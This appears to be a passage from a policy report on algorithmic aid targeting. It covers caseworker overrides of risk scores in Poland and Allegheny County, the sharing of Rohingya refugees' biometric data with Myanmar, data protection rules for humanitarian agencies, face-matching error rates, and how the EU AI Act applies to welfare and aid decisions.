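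A lottery is the cheapest option. Jain and colleagues (2024), among others, have argued for some randomness in allocation. In a partial lottery, an agency helps the clearest cases first and draws lots among those near the cut-off. In the worked example, teams could clear every site above 0.75 and draw lots for the other 50 clearances among the 100 sites between 0.65 and 0.75. They would clear about 254 mined sites instead of 255, and in exchange no family or village would be refused every year because of an almost meaningless difference in score. Avoiding repeated refusals matters more when several programmes share one register, as Jordan plans.

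A lottery selects sites without checking who is in need. Inspecting those 100 sites would raise the total to about 273, so an agency that can afford the inspections should do them. People may also find a lottery hard to accept when a child has stepped on a mine in a field that wasn't selected. A lottery is easier to defend for cash grants when no affordable check could show which families are in greater need, provided the agency holds the draw in public and lets families who lose enter again.

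## Poland and Allegheny County: whether staff correct wrong scores

Checking uncertain cases helps only if the checker can tell when a score is wrong. In an aid office, the checker is usually a caseworker with a file and a score. Relief agencies seldom publish what caseworkers do with the scores, so this section uses records from Poland's job centres and a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, two public services outside humanitarian aid.

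Staff may follow a computer's recommendation despite available information that contradicts it, which is called automation bias. They may also ignore useful recommendations, often after seeing the computer make a mistake, which is called algorithm aversion. A high override rate is therefore no proof of good oversight. If a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong, a reviewer who reverses 20% of all the decisions at random corrects 20 mistakes and creates 180 new ones. Oversight works only if staff override a much larger share of the wrong scores than of the right ones.

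### Poland's three profiles

In May 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The system used data such as people's "readiness" to work, where they lived and any disabilities, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. The profile determined which kinds of help a job centre could offer, such as job placement, vocational training or an apprenticeship. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* links the system to pressure on job centres to become more efficient after the 2007 financial crisis.

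About a third of unemployed people got the profile for those thought to lack "employment potential", according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. This profile formally excluded them from most job programmes, so a mistake could deny someone help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the computer had reached its result, to challenge it or to demand that a person step in.

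Only the clerk could then change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation (2016), a Polish digital-rights group that criticised the system as opaque and discriminatory, found that clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100. They lacked time, feared having to justify the change to their superiors, and believed the computer was objective.

Nearly all the profiles might have been right, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that clerks missed many errors. But if even 5% were wrong, clerks would have left at least four-fifths of the errors in place. The reasons for the low rate are more damning, because none of them concerns whether the profile suited the person.

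Clerks also had no control over the rules in the software. Mazur compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to implement and found discrepancies that went well beyond what adapting a law for a computer requires and pointed to political decisions.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in June 2018 because the government had set out what data to collect in a ministerial regulation, when the constitution required an act of parliament. The government then scrapped the profiles, ending the system in 2019. The ruling didn't settle whether the profiles were accurate or whether clerks reviewed them adequately.

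### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a model has given them a score from 1 to 20. The model uses county records to estimate the risk that the authorities will later remove each child from home and the risk that someone will report the family again. Screeners see the highest score for any child on the call. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without investigating.

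For a time, some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros for facts that should have counted. A family with a long history could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment, recalculating the scores that screeners should have seen and comparing them with the scores they did see and the decisions made. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation.

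Screeners did use the tool. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after adopting it, but the mix of calls it investigated changed. Among calls that warranted the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Screeners were also less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
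| Score on screen 11 to 15, but too low | Almost 60% |
| Score on screen 11 to 15, and correct or too high | About 30% |

Screeners were much better at catching scores that were too low. They investigated high-risk families at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The evidence that they caught mistaken mandatory labels is weaker. They closed 43% of calls with a mistaken label, compared with 34% of all calls with the label, so more than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation.

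The visits that followed suggest the screeners had good reasons. In the 11-to-15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners closed, so the study doesn't show how many children the screeners missed. The "correct" score is also only a prediction, and most of the errors were small.

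De-Arteaga and colleagues also couldn't vary the working conditions to find out why the screeners succeeded. One possible reason is that the software showed no inputs or explanation. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, but it might also have made screeners less likely to open the original records.

Staff can also correct individual calls without finding the fault in the software. A supervisor could have looked for it by tracking how often staff investigated low-scoring calls. A sudden rise would have been a reason to check the software, even if no screener could say what was wrong with it.

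### Overrides and racial gaps

Staff who can override a biased score can correct it, but they can also add their own bias. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county introduced the tool. Among calls that should have received the mandatory label, rates rose for both groups, slightly more for white children. They found no sign that screeners followed the recommendations selectively in a way that worsened racial inequality.

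*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a later study, was more favourable to the screeners. It drew on four years of calls and interviews with staff. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 percentage points with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The 20-point figure is hypothetical, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone, and a smaller gap doesn't show which children needed a visit.

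In Kentucky bail decisions, by contrast, Albright (2019) found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely, and both patterns widened the racial gap in detention.

There is no general answer to whether overrides make a system fairer. To find out, an aid agency would have to record the household's group and the reason for each override, then check whether reviewers repeatedly favour one group. This check matters most where the reviewer comes from the same village as the applicants, as the favouritism in Malawi's cash programme showed.

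### What the screeners had and the clerks lacked

Screeners in Allegheny County had information that the fault hadn't affected. They heard the call, and they could open the county records that the software had wrongly read as zeros. A Polish clerk met the unemployed person in the same interview that produced the answers the computer scored. The clerk might notice that the person was more capable than those answers suggested, but had less independent evidence to support that judgment.

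The screeners' job was to decide what to do about each call, whereas the clerks lacked the time to question a profile. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely more on a computer's advice.

Polish clerks and Allegheny County screeners both had formal authority to disagree with the computer. The most important difference may be that the Polish profile took effect unless the clerk changed it, while most Allegheny County scores came with no recommended decision, so the screener had to make one.

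Staff in the two places also faced different obstacles to overruling a score. A Polish clerk who changed a profile had to defend the change, while one who left a wrong profile alone was unlikely to be questioned about it. In Allegheny County, a screener needed permission to close a call labelled mandatory but could investigate a low-scoring family without asking anyone. That may help explain why screeners corrected low scores more thoroughly than high ones, though fear of leaving a child in danger would have the same effect.

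The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well. An aid agency that replaces home visits with a formula could lose this skill through staff turnover within a few years.

These explanations are plausible, but the two services differ in many other ways, and two cases can't show how much each factor contributed.

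### What controlled experiments add

Experiments can change one condition at a time, and their results are mostly discouraging. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimate the risk that each would miss court or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw a model's estimate. Those who saw it predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the model alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate the model or their own predictions were. The scores led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

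A 2021 experiment by the same researchers, with 2,140 participants, came closer to aid because one of its tasks was to decide on government loans. Seeing a risk score made participants more reluctant to accept any given level of risk, which reduced the aid they approved by 8.3%. A score can change how people weigh a risk as well as how they estimate it. A fraud score could similarly make staff in an aid office more cautious about every application.

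Most of those participants were amateurs with nothing at stake, but later studies of professionals are not much more encouraging. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

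*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) reports on a trial in a real court, where the judge saw a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the assessment didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. But the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, so the trial doesn't support removing the human.

These results may differ from Allegheny County's because the reviewers had different information. Green and Chen's participants had a short profile and no way to find out more, while the screeners had a phone call and a database. A reviewer who sees only the data the model used can't reduce the uncertainty in its prediction, so an override is mostly a guess. An agency that can't afford to give its reviewers new information, such as the results of a home visit, probably shouldn't count their review as a safeguard.

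### Can human oversight make things worse?

Green (2021) argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 policies with this requirement and found that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, though few had tested that assumption. If people can't, the policy lets a government adopt a faulty or controversial system by promising that someone will catch the mistakes, and it lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility when nobody does. Green uses Allegheny County as one of his examples.

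Poland fits the argument even better. Because clerks could change any profile, a wrong one could look like their fault, even though they hadn't chosen the criteria or the workload and the ministry had never published how the tool worked.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

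The Allegheny County study partly answers Green, because it shows trained staff correcting wrong scores in a real service. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should let staff override the scores. But Green could reply that nobody had tested the screeners' ability to catch errors before the fault happened to reveal it.

Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that effective oversight requires an overseer with enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. In practice, Polish clerks fell short on at least the first two. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2022), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people in such systems can have jobs other than catching errors, such as slowing down a hasty process or giving someone who has been refused a human being to talk to. These benefits don't make the scores more accurate, and an agency shouldn't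 claim that they do.

Green's demand for evidence is the strongest part of his proposal, and an agency could meet it at fairly low cost. Before launch, it could plant 50 wrong scores among 500 practice cases and give staff their normal workload and sources. If staff corrected only five of the 50, nobody could honestly call them a safeguard. If they corrected 35 but also reversed 200 correct scores, they would have introduced more errors than they fixed.

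Democratic approval is harder to get in humanitarian work. Togo built its phone-based programme within months, and refugees usually can't vote where they receive aid. An agency could still approve and test a targeting method between emergencies, as agencies do with flood triggers, and include recipients in the review.

### A queue that never rejects anyone

Some developers accept that oversight often fails and try to limit what the machine may do. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model for deciding which households get aid first. The model scores households on seven ethical criteria, predicts how different aid packages would help, and builds a queue within a budget. A person then reviews the queue, and the system "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak cites Green's work and doesn't claim that human review guarantees a good result.

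The rule makes a difference when a computer would otherwise stop a payment or demand money back. Nowak mentions two such scandals, Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. If a person must act before a family's existing benefit can end, the family keeps its money when no one acts.

When there is too little money for new applicants, doing nothing has the opposite effect. Staff work down the queue until the budget runs out. The families below that point get no aid, just as if they had been rejected, though no machine and perhaps no person has rejected them.

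Nowak's own demonstration used 400,000 invented households and a budget of $12 million. Without breaking the rule, the planner gave aid to 109,650 of the 272,508 households that couldn't cover their basic needs and gave nothing to the other 162,858.

A low place in the queue didn't always mean less need. Of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores, only 384 received aid. The planner ranks packages by improvement per dollar and counts improvement by household, so closing the same relative gap counts equally for a family of eight and a family of two. Large families cost more to help, so they tend to rank lower. Among the top 1,000, the households left out typically needed 55% more money each month for basic needs than those that got aid.

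| Household's moral rank, of 400,000 | Share of basic needs it can't cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | Aid costing $125 |
| 281 | 97% | Nothing |
| 221,544 | 6% | Aid costing $40 |

A reviewer who starts at the top of the queue sees the third family and may never see the second. Nowak acknowledges that the queue puts cheap improvements first, rather than the greatest need, that reviewers have to know this, and that a programme might need an explicit fairness constraint. But at ten minutes per household, reviewing all 272,508 cases would take about 45,000 hours, or 25 people working for a year. An agency short of money would be tempted to review only the families it can pay.

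The whole model is also untested on real judgements. Nowak set the moral preferences of a simulated population, generated about 104 million responses from it, and found that the model could recover those preferences. This shows that the method can find the kind of pattern it was built to find. The only human data were 46 trial sessions from 12 people, and Nowak didn't train the model on them.

He ran the planner on four real household surveys, with enough money to cover a quarter of the total shortfall. It left out between 23% and 78% of the households that the surveys' hunger indicators placed in the worst two of four categories. The highest and lowest figures come from different countries with different data, and some of the indicators were filled in with estimates. The rule depends on human reviewers correcting such a queue, and nobody has tested whether they would.

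To close the gap, an agency would have to treat the funding cutoff as a decision that a named person makes and signs. Each family below the cutoff should get a date after which waiting counts as a refusal, along with the reason for it and a right to appeal. Reviewers should see each family's level of need beside its place in the queue, and should check some cases from both above and below the cutoff.

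The agency would also have to reserve money for the families that reviewers move up, as Jordan would for successful appeals. Aid in Nowak's demonstration cost about $109 per household on average, so reserving 2% of the budget, or $240,000, would pay for roughly 2,200 families. Even at twice the average cost, that would be enough for all 616 families that the planner passed over among the top 1,000.

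## Rohingya refugees: what data may be collected for aid and who may see it

A model needs information about a family to score it, and caseworkers need information to catch a wrong score, so agencies build large databases of poor and displaced people. The registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh shows where such data can end up. Nobody used a predictive model there, but the records hold much of what a targeting model would need, such as each family's members, address and disabilities.

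### Registration for aid, and lists for Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. Myanmar effectively denies them citizenship, and a military campaign in 2017 drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. From June 2018, the Bangladeshi government and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, jointly registered the refugees. Staff recorded each family's members, place of origin and relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Bangladesh then gave every refugee over 12 a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services.

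Bangladesh also wanted the data so that it could send refugees back to Myanmar. The two countries had agreed to check first who had lived there. Between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other details, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021). UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that the data in those sent from 2019 onwards, including thumbprint images, came from the joint registration.

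Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said that staff had told them to register for the card and hadn't mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. One man noticed on his way home that his receipt had a box for sharing data with Myanmar, and that someone had marked it "yes" without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Staff did ask one man, who agreed because he didn't think he could refuse and still get the card. Twenty-one of the 24 later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 hid in other camps.

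UNHCR denied wrongdoing. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), it said that staff had asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's consent at least twice, and explained that those who refused would get the same aid. It told Human Rights Watch that it had found no harm to refugees from the sharing, though it accepted that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.

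Twenty-four interviews can't show how often staff skipped the question, especially since most of the people interviewed were on the return lists. It is more damaging that UNHCR doesn't dispute that its staff registered refugees without first discussing specific risks with them. It also doesn't dispute that it did only several smaller risk assessments, and not the full data protection impact assessment (a study of what could go wrong for the people in the records) that its policy requires before such transfers.

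UNHCR said the vast majority had agreed, but not how many had refused. The 830,000 names are about 94% of the 880,000 refugees it counted in 2021. The comparison is rough because some names went to Myanmar before the joint registration had produced any data, but it suggests that either very few families refused or the lists included some that had refused. Some refugees had protested against the registration because they feared forced returns, so near-universal agreement would be weak evidence that people chose freely.

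### New uses for the same records

By August 2026 the planned returns still hadn't happened, according to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). Myanmar had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 names on Bangladesh's list. It accepted 308,797 as former residents, couldn't verify 113,507 and accused 4,241 of what it called terrorist activities. That accusation could endanger refugees who return, even voluntarily. One man told Human Rights Watch he feared Myanmar had cleared him for return in order to arrest him.

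Some Rohingya families have lost food aid for refusing to give data. In 2023 UNHCR announced a compulsory biometric update in two older camps and warned that refugees who didn't take part would lose supplies, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*. By June 2025, 300 to 400 families in those camps had lost food aid and cooking fuel, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025). Afzol Mia, a refugee in Bangladesh since 1991, said in The Diplomat's *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025), "They said it was optional, then they took away our food."

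The families said they had lost access to clinics too. UNHCR told Biometric Update that health facilities remained open to everyone and that the families could still register at any time. It argued that shrinking funds made it critical to stop aid from going to the wrong people. The 2021 dispute was about passing data to Myanmar, whereas these families refused to give biometrics at all. The cut-off therefore doesn't show that UNHCR broke its earlier promise.

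UNHCR also said in 2025 that it doesn't share Rohingya biometrics with Myanmar. That can be true even though Bangladesh sent Myanmar data from the joint registration.

An arrangement due to start in 2026 widens access to the records within Bangladesh. Seven government bodies, including the Election Commission, the passport department and the telecoms regulator, can see them through a new database. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists better protection, legal SIM cards and fewer false entries on voter rolls among the benefits, and says Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data on to Myanmar. Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya Reject UNHCR-Bangladesh Biometric Data Agreement, Fear Persecution* (2025) reported strong opposition from refugees and claimed that intelligence agencies would get access, but UNHCR's list of bodies with access doesn't name any.

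The link has already caused trouble for Bangladeshi citizens. Mizanur Rahman, a 21-year-old from a village that is now inside a camp, applied for a passport so he could work in Saudi Arabia. His fingerprints matched a refugee record, and officials turned him away. His father had registered the whole family for relief after the 2017 influx, when Mizanur was a child. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* reports that about 1,000 people have applied to have their names removed from the refugee database. UNHCR will remove only those whose citizenship the government confirms.

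Officials attribute this to false registrations, and they are partly right, because some families paid camp leaders or registration staff to add them. But the children in those families didn't make that choice, and when the families registered, a false entry would probably only have misdirected some rice. Once the government connected the databases, the same entry could leave someone without a passport. An agency that allows a new use of its records has to ask whether they are accurate enough for it.

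### Consent when refusal costs food

The Red Cross's main guide to these questions is Marelli's *Handbook on data protection in humanitarian action* (third edition, 2024). According to its chapter *Legal Bases for Personal Data Processing*, people haven't consented freely if they have no real choice, can't refuse without suffering for it, or don't understand the consequences. If an agency can't give someone aid without their consent, it can't use that consent as its legal basis for processing their data.

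In the chapter's main example, which closely resembles the survey behind a proxy means test, an agency asks families about their livelihoods and vulnerabilities to plan aid. The agency should explain why it wants the answers, but asking for consent wouldn't be meaningful, because a family in great need will accept whatever comes with the aid. The chapter also advises against relying on consent when technology makes the flow of data too complex for people to judge. That advice would apply to most models built on phone records, such as Togo's.

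Agencies can use several other legal bases instead.

- Vital interest applies when someone could come to harm unless the agency handles their data, as when it registers flood victims for food and water.
- Public interest applies when the law gives the agency a humanitarian task, as it does for UNHCR and WFP. It suits large distributions where staff can't ask everyone.
- Legitimate interest covers the agency's own work, such as protecting its computer systems, unless people's rights outweigh it.
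- A contract or a legal obligation can also justify using data, though these matter less for choosing who gets aid.

With any of the first three, the agency should tell people what it is doing and let them object. For public and legitimate interest, the handbook also requires that the data be necessary, not just convenient.

According to its *Privacy Notice*, UNHCR now relies on its mandate, rather than consent, to collect refugees' data in Bangladesh. This is more honest than collecting signatures from people who can't realistically say no, but it also removes their formal power to refuse. The notice gives refugees a right to object but says that objecting may lead to deregistration and the loss of aid, so they are no freer to object than they were to withhold consent.

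UNHCR needs a name and the size of the family to hand out food, but feeding the family does not seem to require giving its fingerprints to the Election Commission. Bangladesh has reasonable grounds for wanting to know who lives on its territory and who is on its voter rolls. Those are the state's purposes, however, and a family that objects to them should still receive food.

Sending data to Myanmar is different, because a refugee could reasonably want to prove a right to return. Consent can work here if refugees are asked for it separately from food aid. Human Rights Watch recommends a separate exercise and a strict barrier between the databases. It also wants refugees to be able to withdraw their consent, but withdrawal does little once Myanmar has a copy of the data, so the safest time to ask is when someone wants to go back.

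### What the rules require at an aid decision

The handbook is one of several sets of rules. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together UN agencies, the Red Cross and charities, revised its guidance on data responsibility in 2023. The guidance also covers data without names, which matters for targeting because an armed group can use a map of the poorest villages to find where a minority lives. Under the guidance, the agencies in each crisis should agree on which data are sensitive and who may receive them.

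The table shows what the main rules mean for staff who are about to use a family's record to decide on aid.

| Rule | What staff should settle first | What happened with the Rohingya records |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | Whether the agency collected the record for this decision or a closely related one | Registration for aid also supplied lists for return, and now helps to check voter rolls |
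| Minimum data | Whether each item could change who gets aid or how much | UNHCR collects ten fingerprints and, from most people, two iris scans |
| Impact assessment | What could happen to these people if the data spread, given their history | UNHCR did several risk assessments but no full one |
| Retention | When to delete the record or review the need for it | UNHCR keeps it for as long as the person is "of concern" and it is needed for aid or protection |
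| Sharing | The least that each partner must know | Aid partners can verify a refugee without receiving the biometrics, but government bodies get photographs and fingerprints |

UNHCR's arrangement for aid partners is a good model for sharing data. Staff at a food distribution point need only a yes or no on whether a person is entitled to a ration that day.

The rule of collecting only the minimum data is harder to apply to a predictive model, because nearly any item might improve the predictions a little. In Togo, location alone predicted living standards nearly as well as all the phone data combined, so an agency could decide that the small gain doesn't justify analysing whom people call. But a record of where someone goes is among the most dangerous things to leak, so the number of items collected is a poor measure of the risk.

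Rules for AI overlap with those for refugee data. The UN's 2022 principles for ethical AI call for a defined purpose, fairness, privacy and human oversight across its agencies. For an aid decision, this would mean checking that the agency has approved the model for that use and that someone can change the result. Staff may not follow such rules. Magan Naidoo, WFP's chief data officer, says that only about 3.5% of humanitarian staff have expert knowledge of AI and that some try out tools without their organisation's safeguards (Mukherjee, 2026, *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*). A caseworker who pastes a list of families into a public chatbot has shared their data outside the agency, even if its policy forbids this.

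### Testing for fairness with less data

Collecting as little data as possible can conceal discrimination. Suppose a formula leaves out 50% of poor families from the majority and 60% of those from a minority. Without a record of who belongs to which group, the agency sees only the average exclusion rate. But that record would also help anyone trying to find the minority. For the Rohingya, deleting the ethnicity column would hardly protect them, because being in the database marks a person as Rohingya.

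Data on disability and ethnicity should probably be handled differently. A programme that pays more to disabled people, as Jordan's does, has to record disability for everyone who claims the extra money. It can usually ask whether someone has difficulty walking or seeing, without requiring a diagnosis. Ethnicity seldom changes how much food a family needs, so there is much less reason to record it in the main register.

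A separate audit sample is the best compromise for such traits. A team outside the programme asks a sample of families about their ethnicity and living standards, links the answers to the programme's decisions through a code, reports only the error rates for each group, and then destroys the link. The fairness tests in Togo also relied on survey data, so applicants didn't have to state their ethnicity to get cash. Families can consent more freely here than at registration, because they lose nothing by refusing.

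The sample has to be fairly large. With 400 poor families from each group, the margin of error on a gap of 10 percentage points is about 7 points. With 100 from each, it is about 14 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the minority makes up 5% of households and a third of them are poor, a simple random sample would need 24,000 households to include 400 poor minority families. In villages where half the households belong to the minority, 2,400 households would be enough, though the result might not hold elsewhere.

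The agency could instead guess each family's group from its village or surname. If the groups are of equal size and 80% of the guesses for each are right, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6 points. Such guesses can reveal a large bias but may hide a moderate one, and the families have not agreed to be labelled. A trusted outside body could also hold the sensitive traits and run the test. This would keep the traits from the people who decide on aid, but it would create another database to protect.

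An audit sample can also miss people, because frightened families may refuse to answer and a sample from the register leaves out everyone who never registered, including people who refused to give fingerprints. Interviewers should visit some households that aren't on any list. Results for very small groups can also identify people, so a report shouldn't give separate figures for, for example, the three disabled women in one village.

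### Stolen records and matched photographs

In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross discovered that intruders had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people. Many were missing persons and their relatives, detainees, or children separated from their families. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had supplied the records. The organisation said the intruders had got in about 70 days earlier through a security flaw it had failed to patch in time.

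The breach hit the organisation behind the leading handbook on the subject, in a programme with an obviously good purpose. Purpose limits and sharing agreements restrain only people who intend to follow them. Deleting old cases would have reduced what the intruders could reach, but tracing a missing child requires a name and a last known location. Protecting data like these therefore depends mainly on fast security updates and tight access controls. An agency that can't manage them should think carefully before adding phone records or fingerprints.

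WFP also compares photographs of the people on its lists to find anyone who has registered twice. Naidoo says human teams took an immense amount of time to do this and still made errors, whereas AI can do it quickly. Removing duplicates can free food for others, which is a serious argument for the practice when WFP has so little. But the interview includes no error rate for the software and no explanation of what happens to a family after a match.

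Even very small error rates matter here because a million photographs make about 500 billion pairs to compare. Suppose 10,000 people have registered twice and the software finds them all.

| False matches | False alerts | Share of all alerts that are real duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million pairs | 500,000 | 2% |
| One in 100 million pairs | 5,000 | 67% |

Even in the second row, automatic cutoffs would wrongly end aid to thousands of families. Checking all 15,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours, which a large agency could manage. Checking the alerts in the first row would take 85,000 hours.

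Errors may also be more common for some groups than for others. The US standards institute NIST reported in 2019 that many face-matching systems produced far more false matches for people from East and West Africa than for people from Eastern Europe. WFP works in many African countries, so it should use an audit sample to measure the error rate among the people it serves. A match shouldn't stop anyone's food until a staff member has compared the two records and heard from the family.

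## The EU AI Act and United Nations immunity: who answers for a wrong decision

If WFP's face-matching software mistakes two sisters for one person and their family loses its food aid, someone should have to explain the decision and correct it. Whether the law requires this depends on which organisation made the decision and where the family lives. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is probably the most detailed law on such software. Once its main duties apply, it will give a family in Lisbon some real protection. A family in Malawi that gets aid from a European charity can expect much less, and UN immunity leaves a refugee in Bangladesh with almost no way to challenge a decision in court.

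### A welfare office in Europe

The Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. Point 5(a), reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to judge people's eligibility for essential public assistance.

Suppose a city welfare office has 5,000 applicants for income support and money for 2,000, and uses a model to rank them by estimated need. The European Commission's set of examples, *Essential Services*, classifies this use as high-risk because the order affects who gets help and when. It also classifies software that only flags suspicious applications for a caseworker as high-risk. A queue like Nowak's, in which the software never rejects anyone, would also be high-risk if a public authority used it to rank applicants.

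The Act exempts listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work, such as translating an application. But under the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Estimating a family's living standard from its personal data is profiling, so the office couldn't avoid its duties by calling the ranking preparatory.

Four articles matter most here.

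- Article 14 requires whoever builds the system to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, reverse its output and stop it.
- Article 26 covers the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the office must give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also use relevant and representative data, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using AI. A public authority can't use a system that is missing from the EU's register.
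- Article 27 requires a rights impact assessment before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* says it must cover who could be harmed and how, how people will oversee the system, and what the office will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The office sends the results to the national regulator.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision seriously affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. In the European Commission's *Article 86*, this means a "clear and meaningful" account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Jordan's message that a family was "not among the poorest" would probably fail this test.

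The duties are useful but leave large gaps. An explanation doesn't reopen the case, so a refused family still depends on national law for an appeal. The Act also doesn't require the office to show that its staff catch errors, so the office could meet the paperwork requirements even if its reviewers corrected as little as Poland's clerks did. The builder must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but these four articles don't require the office to publish how many poor families it leaves out.

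National governments could close some of these gaps. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that governments may demand stricter checks before public bodies use a system. A country that accepted this reading could require a test with planted errors.

### Dates, and a reason to keep an old formula

The duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

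The Act applies to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare office that launches its ranking in November 2027 could run it for another 32 months without meeting these duties.

This gives the office a reason not to change the system. Proxy means tests need regular updates, but the amendment doesn't say whether recalculating the weights from a new survey counts as a significant design change. If it does, an office could avoid the new duties by keeping an old formula that misses more poor families.

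The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the postponed sections, so it would follow the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. A person refused benefits in 2026 probably can't rely on that right.

In the meantime, EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and gives people a right to information about the logic behind them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others rely heavily on the score.

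It's also uncertain which formulas count as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A regression fitted to survey data seems to qualify, but the Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some established uses of linear regression. An office that uses an ordinary proxy means test could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover the test, even if the test's errors are as large as a machine-learning model's.

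### The same ranking abroad, and a drought trigger

The Act would apply to a European charity that used the same ranking to choose cash recipients in Malawi, because it covers deployers established in the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. But Nowak notes that point 5(a) covers a charity's tool only if the charity acts on behalf of a public authority. If the charity runs its own programme with private donations, the ranking isn't high-risk under that point, and the main duties don't apply.

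The law is unclear about the many charities that spend government money. A charity funded by Germany's development ministry may be acting for a public authority or may only be receiving a grant. If it runs a programme for Malawi's government, it is unclear whether "public authorities" includes foreign ones.

Even if the ranking is high-risk under the Act, a family in Malawi may not have the right to an explanation. The text reproduced by Better Regulation lists "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those the Act applies to. The charity could then have to keep logs and train its overseers but owe no explanation to the people it ranks. Data protection law may be more useful to the family, because it binds organisations established in the EU wherever the people in their records live.

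The third system is a trigger run by a European development agency. It releases money when a model predicts a failed rainy season in one region. It doesn't judge any individual's eligibility, so point 5(a) doesn't apply. Point 5(d) covers AI that dispatches emergency services. In the European Commission's examples, it covers a wildfire system that automatically sends out crews, but not general disaster forecasting. A similar tool that only prepares information for a human commander is exempt. Cash for farmers is probably not an emergency first response, so point 5(d) wouldn't cover the trigger even if it released the money automatically.

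| Duty | Welfare office | European charity in Malawi | Regional drought trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight, data checks and logs | Yes | Only if it acts for a public authority | No |
| Rights impact assessment | Yes | Only if it also counts as providing a public service | No |
| Explanation to the person affected | Yes | Probably not | No |
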